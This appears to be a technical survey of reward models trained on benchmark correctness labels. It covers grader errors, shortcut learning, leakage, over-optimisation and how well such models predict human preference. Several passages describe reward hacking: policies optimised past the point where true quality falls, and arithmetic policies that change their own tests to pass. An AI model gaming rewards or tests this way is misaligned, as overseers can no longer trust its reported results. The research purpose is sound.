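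Checking a sample of labels by hand is the most reliable way to find which errors a grader makes. If a check of 100 random labels finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. The checked labels can also help in training. *ABC-Align* (2026) combines a small set of human labels, 1% to 10% of the data, with many cheaper labels that contain errors.

A sample of passes used to check the grader must cover hard questions separately. If the grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, fewer than 1% of its passes are wrong on questions that the model answers correctly 95% of the time, but 68% are wrong on questions that the model answers correctly 5% of the time. Easy questions supply most of the passes, so a random sample could make the grader look accurate even if most of the passes on hard questions were mistakes.

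## What can the reward model learn instead of quality?

Even if every label is right, a reward model can learn the wrong thing. Any feature that separates better responses from worse ones lowers its training loss, even if that feature has nothing to do with quality.

### Features that happen to go with correctness

Suppose the correct response is the shorter one in 80% of a developer's preference pairs, perhaps because the policy writes longer responses when it can't solve a problem. A reward model that uses only length can order 80% of the pairs correctly. If it scores the shorter response $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4 points, above the longer one, its average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Comparing lengths is much easier than checking algebra, so the model may well learn this shortcut first. The shortcut works equally well on held-out pairs from the same source, so testing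 on them won't reveal it.

Pairing responses to the same question removes shortcuts that depend on the question, but the reward model can still favor a response for its length, layout or style. Taking both responses from the same language model removes differences between authors, but a single model may still write differently when it is right and when it is wrong. A developer can quickly check for such shortcuts by measuring how often a simple rule, such as "choose the shorter response", agrees with the labels. If it agrees 80% of the time, the developer can remove pairs until it agrees about half the time.

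Another option is to build pairs that differ in little except correctness. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained partly on Code-Preference-Pairs, whose makers inserted bugs into programs and paired the broken versions with corrected ones. The two programs in a pair have much the same length, layout and variable names. Inserting a bug can leave a trace, such as a comment that mentions the error. The makers removed these comments so that a reward model couldn't use them to identify the broken program.

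Inserted bugs may not resemble the mistakes that language models make on their own, such as solving the wrong problem. Pairs of naturally written programs, like those in *AceCoder*, contain realistic mistakes but do not control for style, so a mixture may work better than either. Chen and colleagues mixed the code pairs with three other collections, so they did not measure how much the code pairs helped. Their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 63.2% on the code questions of RM-Bench, where guessing would score 50%. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors despite misleadingly polished style, and code was the judge's weakest subject on it.

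### Right verdicts with poor reasons

A judge that writes a critique before its verdict gives some indication of what it relied on. In one example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), a judge compared two explanations of the French Revolution. It chose the better one because of its structure and called both factually correct. A human reviewer had preferred the same response because the other contained historical errors.

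A reward model can easily reach the right verdict through flawed reasoning, because a comparison has only two possible verdicts and a guess is right half the time. In mathematics, it is hard to reach the right final answer by chance, and Wang and colleagues found that right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare on MATH-500. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written reasons, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge.

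A judge that reaches right verdicts for the wrong reasons may do more harm in reinforcement learning than its accuracy suggests. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared RRM-32B, the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, with the general model Qwen3-14B. Their accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three tests. But on HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's right verdicts rested on the wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training the same policy. The rewards rose in both cases, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The judges may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the wrong reasons caused the decline.

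Chen and colleagues tried to make their judge, RightDiff, rely on the differences that matter. It lists up to six differences between the responses, quotes evidence for each and marks it as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. RightDiff then turns the material differences into criteria, compares the responses on each and gives a verdict.

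A much larger language model wrote the example judgements for training. When it wrote the criteria, it was given the list of differences but not the responses, so it could not invent criteria to justify preferring one response. Chen and colleagues discarded examples with the wrong verdict or with quotations that did not appear in the responses. They trained the judge on 50,000 examples, then applied reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that it judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

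The reward depends on both the verdict and the evidence. If the reference judgement contains $K$ points and $s_k$ is the degree to which the judge's claims match point $k$, from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{verdict is right}]\times\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

If the reference has four points and the judge matches three of them with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the reward is 0.6 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Only the judge's first $K$ claims count, and each can match only one point. When Chen and colleagues removed the limit on the number of claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

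The table compares ways of training the 8-billion-parameter judge. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the share of correct verdicts that were not based on the reference evidence.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict, wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example judgements only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Then rewards for verdict and evidence, added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
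| Then the two rewards multiplied (RightDiff) | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding the verdict alone raised the RewardBench score but lowered the RM-Bench score, so a developer who checked only RewardBench would have thought the judge had improved. The figures for wrong evidence are less reliable because models from the Qwen family wrote the reference evidence and checked the matches during training, so the final judge may partly have learned what these models tend to mention. The 4.3-point gain on RM-Bench over verdict-only training is more reliable because that test counts only verdicts.

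Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse, but does not always do so. Lai and colleagues found that it raised the share of poor reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40% to 47% for a 14-billion-parameter judge, but barely changed it for an 8-billion-parameter one. Rewarding a verdict only when its reasons also matched a reference lowered the share to 29% and 35%, respectively. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that rewarding both verdicts and reasons produced scores averaging five percentage points higher than verdict-only training.

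Wang and colleagues gave the judge 1 point for a right verdict, plus a bonus if its main arguments were close enough to those in a human critique. This raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (They report 64.8%, but their seven individual scores average 63.4%.) The difference was larger when the judges selected programs on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with extra tests. The policy alone solved 77.1% of the problems. Using the judge trained only on verdicts to choose among eight programs lowered this to 75.0%, while using the judge trained with critiques raised it to 86.0%.

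Human-written references also make critiques easier to check. In a small sample of 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5-mini judged quality correctly 49% of the time when it assessed the critique directly, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with a human's. Answer keys don't include critiques, so a developer using benchmark labels would have to pay people to write them or trust a language model to do it.

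### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when test material, or something very like it, also appears in the training data. Splitting preference pairs at random is the easiest way to cause it. A question with five correct and three incorrect responses gives 15 pairs, and each response appears in several. If a developer holds out a random 20% of the pairs, there is about a 96% chance that both responses in a given test pair also appear in training pairs. A correct response is the better one in every pair that includes it, so the reward model can order the responses in these test pairs from memory.

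Splitting the data by question keeps the same question from appearing in both the training and test sets, but near-copies can still end up in both. The same competition problem may appear in two collections with different names or numbers, and a filter for identical text will miss it. In software benchmarks, many tasks come from the same repository. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the reward model can learn that project's naming habits and typical fixes, and will score higher than it would on an unfamiliar project. All tasks from a repository should therefore go in the same set.

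Let $\lambda$ be the share of test pairs that leaked, and let $a_{\text{seen}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ be the reward model's accuracy on leaked and new pairs. The measured accuracy is

$$a=\lambda\,a_{\text{seen}}+(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

If a fifth of the test pairs have leaked, and the reward model orders 95% of the leaked pairs and 70% of the new pairs correctly, its measured accuracy is 75%. That is five points above its accuracy on new pairs, a bigger difference than RightDiff gained on RM-Bench over verdict-only training.

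A benchmark that supplied training labels can no longer measure progress. The reward model has learned what that benchmark's grader accepts, including any arbitrary requirements, and a policy trained with the reward model can learn to satisfy the same grader. The policy's score may then rise only because its outputs fit that benchmark better.

Repeated testing causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a developer tries 20 reward models, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 400 test pairs. If their errors are independent, the best result will be about 74% on average, just by luck.

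A stricter test holds out a whole benchmark. A developer with five benchmarks can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each benchmark has served as the test once. Before each round, the developer removes training questions that closely resemble test questions. The final reward model can train on all five, but testing it then requires a sixth benchmark that played no part in choosing the data or settings.

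Comparing the reward model's scores on the held-out benchmark and on unused questions from the training benchmarks shows how much of its skill carries over. The difference can be very large. Mahan and colleagues' scalar scorer, for example, fell below chance on RewardBench's reasoning pairs.

Wang and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison. They trained on HelpSteer3 and used its validation set as one of seven tests. Rewarding good critiques added 2.6 points on that test and an average of 1.7 on the other six. Chen and colleagues also trained on HelpSteer3 and used its validation set to check the judge's reasons. The test questions may have been new, but they came from the same project as the training data.

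Holding out a benchmark does not help if the reward model's base model was already trained on it. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing benchmarks released no more than a month before their base model. Outsiders cannot check the training data of most commercial models, so a recent benchmark is safer.

### Unfamiliar prompts and newer policies

Even a held-out benchmark usually consists of exam-like questions, which state everything needed and have a definite answer. Real users leave out details, change their minds and ask for things that have no answer key. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, reward models trained on benchmark tasks did no better than chance at predicting what happened to code written for real users.

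The responses change too, because developers keep training the policy or replace it. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, did early work on separating changes in prompts from changes in responses. They took a reward model that judged English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

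| Translated text | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Prompts | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| Responses | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Both | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Unfamiliar responses did more harm than unfamiliar prompts. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, and found that even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. This suggests that the reward model made little use of the text it was supposed to compare the summaries with. The mismatched programs in *CodeScaler*'s training pairs guard against this weakness.

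When LeVine and colleagues changed a moderate share of the words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than the reward model's confidence. With heavier changes, confidence fell as well. A reward model may therefore be most misleading on responses that are only somewhat unfamiliar, such as those from a slightly newer policy. But translation and random words are crude substitutes for a newer policy's responses, and heavy changes may alter which response is better.

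In more recent work, Wang and colleagues had human critiques for only part of their training data, so they trained a second model to predict how well a judge's critique would match a human's. When they trained this scorer only on the judge's early critiques, its accuracy gradually declined as reinforcement learning changed what the judge wrote. When they kept updating the scorer on the judge's latest critiques, it stayed accurate and the resulting judge did better.

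Benchmark labels make this kind of update easy. A developer can have the newest policy answer the training questions, grade the responses automatically and train the reward model on the resulting pairs, without new human judgements. This keeps the training data current as the policy's responses change, but it can't make exam questions more like real requests.

### Raising the score too far

Optimisation shifts responses in a particularly harmful way, towards those that the reward model scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of this effect. Measuring it with people would have required a huge number of comparisons, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used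 most of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

The proxy's score kept rising. The gold reward rose with it at first, then levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve in terms of $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the initial one. For best-of-N selection, the gold reward follows

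$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d^2=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how useful the proxy is at first and $\beta$ how quickly it becomes misleading. The gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the peak is at $d=2$, which corresponds to about 150 candidates and a gain of 1. Choosing among 22,000 candidates takes $d$ to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

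For reinforcement learning, the formula is

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

so the decline sets in more slowly as $d$ grows. Larger proxies and more training pairs gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs the proxies were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The penalty for drifting from the initial policy worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

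Random errors alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. When optimisation raises the proxy's score by one point, the true reward rises on average by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The true reward grows more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Since the gold reward did fall, the proxies must have had errors of another kind. Shortcuts are a plausible cause, because making a response longer or more polished can keep raising the score after its quality has stopped improving.

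More training data postpones the peak, but not by much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The theory behind it predicts that the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted drift, equal to $d^2$ in the formulas above. The permitted drift should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by about a quarter.

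The experiments fitted this pattern closely, but the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the results don't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. This distinction matters to benchmark developers because sampling more responses is easier than writing new prompts.

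Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same rise and fall in policies trained directly on preference pairs, as in DPO. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

With benchmark labels, a developer can use the grader in place of the gold model and plot the pass rate against the reward model's score. Cobbe and colleagues saw the pass rate fall beyond 400 candidates. Over-optimisation may also explain the weaker policies trained with AceCodeRM-7B and the collapse that Shum and colleagues observed with a poorly calibrated reward model. The plot can mislead if the grader is flawed, because a policy that exploits the tests will appear to keep improving.

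### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Before a policy finds responses that the reward model scores wrongly, a developer can also search for them. REFORM, a method from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the reward model itself to guide the search. To find good responses with low scores, it starts with a policy trained to write good responses. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most likely next tokens that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. To find bad responses with high scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score.

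Each new response replaces its counterpart in the original pair. If the reward model ranks the new pair incorrectly, the pair goes into the training data with the correct label. Pathmanathan and Huang searched only around the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work had suggested that these influence the reward model most. This added about 4,250 new pairs to a set of 42,537 pairs about helpful and harmless responses.

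The retrained reward models were tested on responses with padding, repeated phrases, misspelt harmful words or harmful words in capitals. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less than they did before retraining, though the reward models became slightly more sensitive to capitals. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. A language-model judge rated policies trained with the retrained reward models at least as safe as those trained with the original ones.

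REFORM assumes that a policy trained to write good responses still writes them when the search pushes it towards low scores. Language models confirmed this for most of the responses, but no person checked the new labels. Pathmanathan and Huang also say that the search cannot find every failure or explain the ones it finds.

The method was tested on two safety datasets, but not with benchmark labels. It might work better with benchmark labels, because a grader can check them. A developer could search for programs that the reward model overrates, run the tests on each, and add only the failing programs to the training data.

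## Does a model trained on correctness predict what people prefer?

A reward model trained on correctness often predicts what people prefer when one response is right and the other is wrong, provided that people can tell which is which. When both responses are right or both are wrong, the answer key gives no label for the pair, so the model's preference depends on patterns it learned from other pairs.

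There are good reasons to expect a reward model trained on correctness to predict what people prefer. People mostly ask questions because they want correct answers, and few would choose a friendly, well-organised explanation that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Training on correctness may also teach the model to recognise sound reasoning, which readers value for its own sake. However, benchmark grades don't measure clarity, tone, whether other programmers could maintain a piece of code, or whether a response shows good judgement, such as by asking before deleting a user's files.

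How much the ungraded qualities matter depends on how often two responses differ in correctness. Let $m$ be the share of pairs with exactly one correct response. In those pairs, let $a$ be the chance that the reward model picks the correct response and $c$ the chance that people do. Let $b$ be the agreement between the reward model and people on all other pairs. If the reward model and people make their mistakes independently, then

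$$P(\text{agree})=m\,\big[ac+(1-a)(1-c)\big]+(1-m)\,b$$

Suppose that $a$ and $c$ are both 0.9, and that the reward model is guessing on the other pairs, so $b=0.5$. If a policy is right half the time, half of its pairs are mixed and agreement is 66%. If the policy is right 90% of the time, only 18% of its pairs are mixed and agreement falls to 56%, although the reward model is just as good at recognising correct answers. The better the policy gets at a subject, the less correctness has to do with which response people choose. The value of $b$ is unknown. It could be well above 0.5 if correct reasoning and clear writing tend to go together, or below 0.5 if the reward model has learned to reward something readers dislike.

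### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the link with real votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They built Preference Proxy Evaluations, the test that Whitehouse and colleagues later used for J1. The human preference part has 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, with 6,120 people choosing between them. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks, each with 32 responses from a single language model. Each benchmark's own grader marked the responses. The team dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, partly to keep out lucky guesses.

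They then tested which half better predicts the results of training with a reward model. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine popular reward models. Llama wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. Each preference pair used the highest-scoring response as the better one and a response drawn at random from the ranking as the worse one. After DPO training on these pairs, the nine trained models went onto Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

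The table lists each reward model's test scores next to the Arena score of the policy trained with it. The human-preference figures cover only the harder prompts and come from *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary by LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena.

| Reward model | Picks the correct response, five benchmarks (%) | MATH only (%) | Matches the human choice, hard prompts (%) | Arena score of the trained policy |
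|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 79 | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 71 | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 73 | 62.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 68 | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 71 | 60.6 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 70 | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 63 | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 70 | 61.0 | 1173 |
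| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 65 | 59.3 | 1172 |

The untrained policy scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement that voters could detect. The 44-point gap between the top and bottom policies means voters would prefer the top one about 56% of the time.

Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on human preferences predicts Arena scores better than accuracy on correctness does. They report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their test and the Arena scores. For accuracy on human preferences, the correlation peaked at 0.80 when they judged each reward model by the kinds of prompt on which it did poorly. In the table, the correlation is 0.71 for matching human choices on hard prompts and 0.60 for picking correct responses. But with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the order of the two predictors could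 easily be due to chance. Accuracy on MATH alone gives 0.75, more than matching human choices on hard prompts. Frick and colleagues also found mathematics to be the most predictive of the five benchmarks, though the best of five will usually look good when it is picked after seeing the results.

Human votes differ from correctness labels partly because people tend to prefer longer responses. LMArena includes a baseline that always picks the longer response. It matched people's choices on 59.8% of the hard prompts, better than three of the nine reward models. On the benchmark half, it picked the correct response only 46% of the time, and only 31% of the time for short Python programs, where the longer program is usually wrong. A reward model trained on those labels could learn to prefer short responses, unlike most Arena voters. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style,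 the human-preference tests became slightly less predictive, while the correctness tests were unaffected.

The experiment offers modest evidence that it does. Among general-purpose reward models, those that recognise right answers tend to train policies that people like. But Frick and colleagues deliberately left out reward models made for a single field or task. The correlation may exist only because more capable reward models do well on everything, and it is weak evidence about a reward model that has never trained on preferences.

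### Selection and training again

*RewardBench 2* has a larger sample but measures a different outcome. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on finding the one good response among four, then had each one choose among 16 responses from one language model on seven other benchmarks. The average test score correlated at 0.87 with the average result after selection. The part of the test about factual errors predicted the results best, and the mathematics part predicted selection results well in both mathematics and code.

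Most of those seven benchmarks grade whether responses are correct or follow precise instructions. Only AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares responses to ordinary requests, comes close to measuring preference. The 0.87 is therefore mainly evidence that skill at recognising correct responses on one set of correctness tasks carries over to another.

Test scores predicted results much less well in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, as long as they suited the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy descended from different versions of a base model, even if the reward model had one of the top scores. They dropped less when the reward model had trained on a different kind of prompt. A developer building a benchmark-trained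 reward model for reinforcement learning should therefore start from a model in the policy's own family, and copy the recipe of a successful reward model instead of downloading that model.

One part of *RewardBench 2* tests whether a reward model scores equally good answers too differently, a fault that correctness training could easily cause. Its questions have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the scores of the right answers close together. If a model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.2 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.9, the order is right, but the gap between "red" and "green" (0.8) is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.3). A policy trained with these scores would gain more from switching from "green" to "red" than from switching from "brown" to "green". Training pairs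 of one correct and one incorrect response don't directly limit the spread of scores among correct responses, so a developer should measure it.

### A maths grader and a reward model for chat

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, tested how rewarding only correct answers affects a policy's conversation. They trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, several times with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run, varying the type of prompt and the source of the reward separately. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions in many subjects with reference answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from a grader or from a Skywork reward model trained on human preferences.

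The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and win rates on two tests of open-ended conversation, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, all in per cent.

| Training prompts | Source of reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Grader | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Grader | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
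| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The maths grader and the reward model on chat prompts gave almost the same MATH500 score, 79.8 and 79.2, but AlpacaEval win rates of 29.9 and 61.2. Those two runs differ in both prompts and reward, so the reward alone does not explain the gap in win rates. Replacing the grader with the reward model on the same mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points, and changing the prompts while keeping the reward model added the other 26.9. On web questions, replacing the grader with the reward model added 12.7 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward matters most when a prompt allows responses to differ in more than the final answer.

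The table also contains evidence that a model trained on correctness does predict what people prefer. Training only for correctness in mathematics raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 4.3% to 29.9% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 26.5% to 64.2%. On Arena-Hard, that is 71% of the improvement that the human-preference reward model achieved on chat prompts. Some of the improvement may have little to do with correctness, because a base model has not been taught to answer requests, and any training that gets it to finish a sensible answer should help. But imitating written mathematics solutions left the AlpacaEval win rate at 5.2%.

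More graded data did not close the remaining gap. Another model built on Qwen3-4B-Base used the same kind of grader on 46 times as many web questions and reached 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. A base model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the smaller one, scoring 35.6% with the maths grader, 39.1% with the reward model on mathematics and 63.6% with the reward model on chat.

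Language models judged all these conversations, so the win rates are only a proxy for human preference. The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval win rates fell to 8.9% for the maths grader and 21.9% for the chat run. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13.

The more important limit is that Yin and colleagues compare a grader with a human-preference reward model and train no reward model on benchmark labels. Such a model could score chat prompts, which a grader cannot, so it might gain some of the benefit that came from changing the prompts. But its scores on chat prompts might equally be nearly random, and the policy might learn nothing useful from them. A run with a benchmark-trained reward model on the same chat prompts would settle this.

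The order of training matters for a developer who can get some preference data. Yin and colleagues trained a policy first with the maths grader and then with the reward model on chat. The policy scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, both higher than the scores from either stage alone. But its AlpacaEval rate was 48.8%, compared with 61.2% from chat training alone.

### Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

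Software maintainers' decisions about which code to accept are a more demanding measure of preference than votes, because maintainers have to keep working with the code they accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these decisions with test results. Maintainers reviewed pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project, written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the PRs that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

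The review was careful but small. Four maintainers from three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, read 296 AI-generated changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Rejection rates ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the agent, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*. Newer agents may well do better, and METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because these agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would.

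If a developer trains a reward model on pairs of passing and failing code changes, the labels will usually match maintainers' preferences, since maintainers have little reason to want code that does not work. But maintainers would still reject half of the passing changes, and the reward model learns to give many of those high scores.

Selecting among several passing changes suffers more. Suppose an agent produces four changes that all pass, and each has an independent 50% chance of being acceptable. At least one is acceptable 94% of the time, but a reward model trained only on test results has no direct evidence about which one, and if it chooses at random it succeeds 50% of the time. In practice the four changes probably share many faults, so the achievable rate is lower than 94%, but the labels still don't distinguish acceptable code from code that only works. This may partly explain why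 the benchmark-trained reward models of Wang, Chen and colleagues failed on real users' code.

### Adding examples of human work

A developer without preference data may still have examples of good human work, which benchmarks often include. GSM8K has written solutions, and the tasks in SWE-bench come from changes that programmers made to real software. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples to supply what the grader leaves out.

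They train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a person rather than the policy produced a given output. It is a kind of reward model, but its labels only record who wrote each text, so nobody has to compare two responses. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is correct}]\times D(x,y)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate. A bug fix that passes its tests and has a 0.3 probability of being human work earns 0.3. One that fails earns nothing, however natural it looks. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so it keeps adapting as the policy's outputs change.

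To see what this rewards, let $\rho(z)$ be how often human work has some feature $z$, and $\pi(z)$ how often the policy's correct outputs have it. The best possible discriminator that sees only this feature gives

$$D^*(z)=\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

If 10% of human stories have an ominous tone but 50% of the policy's do, an ominous story scores $0.1/0.6$, or about 0.17. If a tone appears in 30% of human stories and 10% of the policy's, a story with that tone scores 0.75. Training therefore pushes the policy away from whatever it uses more often than humans do.

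On Python bug fixing, with 22,000 human fixes as examples, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on test results alone. But the policy trained only on tests tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to, while the one trained with the discriminator made small edits, about the size of human fixes. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy.

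Damani and colleagues also tried stories, which have no answer key, so a language model replaced the grader and compared each story with a human-written one. The policy's win rate rose from 2% to 22%. A policy trained on that judge alone won slightly more often, but more than half of its stories were ominous. A separate test used arithmetic problems with a flaw that let the policy change its own tests. The discriminator cut cheating from over 96% of responses to 1%, even though a tenth of the example solutions cheated.

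This method is a promising way to handle ungraded qualities, but it rewards resemblance to human work rather than what people prefer. People also write confusing code and dull stories, and a policy that matches their work will reproduce those flaws. Small edits are only a proxy for what a reviewer wants, and no reviewers rated the fixes. Language models rather than readers judged the stories. Joint training can also be unstable, and the discriminator can rely on trivial features. When given full stories instead of short descriptions of them, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories oscillated during training.

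### Checking with a few hundred human choices

A developer can use a small human sample to check whether a particular benchmark-trained reward model predicts preference in a particular field, which none of these experiments can establish. The developer collects pairs of responses from the policy, shows them in random order to people who would use the system, and counts how often the reward model's preferred response matches theirs. The tutoring study used its 414 human-labelled pairs for this purpose.

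If $\hat p$ is the measured agreement on $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If a reward model agrees with human preferences on 70% of 300 pairs, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/300}$, or about 5 points, so the true agreement probably lies between 65% and 75%. With only 100 pairs, the margin is 9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

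The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a prompt usually aren't. If each prompt contributes $k$ pairs and the correlation between results on the same prompt is $\rho$, a sample of $n$ pairs is only as precise as $n/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent pairs. With five pairs from each of 60 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 pairs are equivalent to about 136 independent ones, and the margin grows to nearly 8 points. Using many prompts with one pair each is better.

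A reward model can also agree with people on 70% of pairs overall while doing no better than chance on the ungraded qualities. Suppose 150 of the 300 pairs have one correct and one incorrect response, and the reward model agrees with people on 90% of them. In the other 150, both responses are correct, and it agrees on 50%. Overall agreement is then 70%. A developer should therefore report the two groups separately, even though each has a wider margin of error (5 percentage points for the first and 8 for the second). Separate figures distinguish $a$ and $c$ from $b$ in the formula for agreement, which no ranking of whole models can do.

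A model's agreement with people also has to be compared with a simple baseline and with how often people agree with each other. On the hard Arena prompts, judging by length alone agreed with people 60% of the time, and the best automatic judge, an ensemble of language models, reached only 69%. An agreement rate of 70% would be excellent on those prompts but poor in a field where experts agree with each other 95% of the time. Having two people judge some of the same pairs shows how much agreement is possible.

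To compare two reward models, the developer should score both on the same pairs and look at those where they disagree. If the new model is right and the old one wrong on 45 of 300 pairs, and the reverse is true on 30, the new model is ahead by 5 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is 5.6 points, so the sample does not establish that the new model is better.

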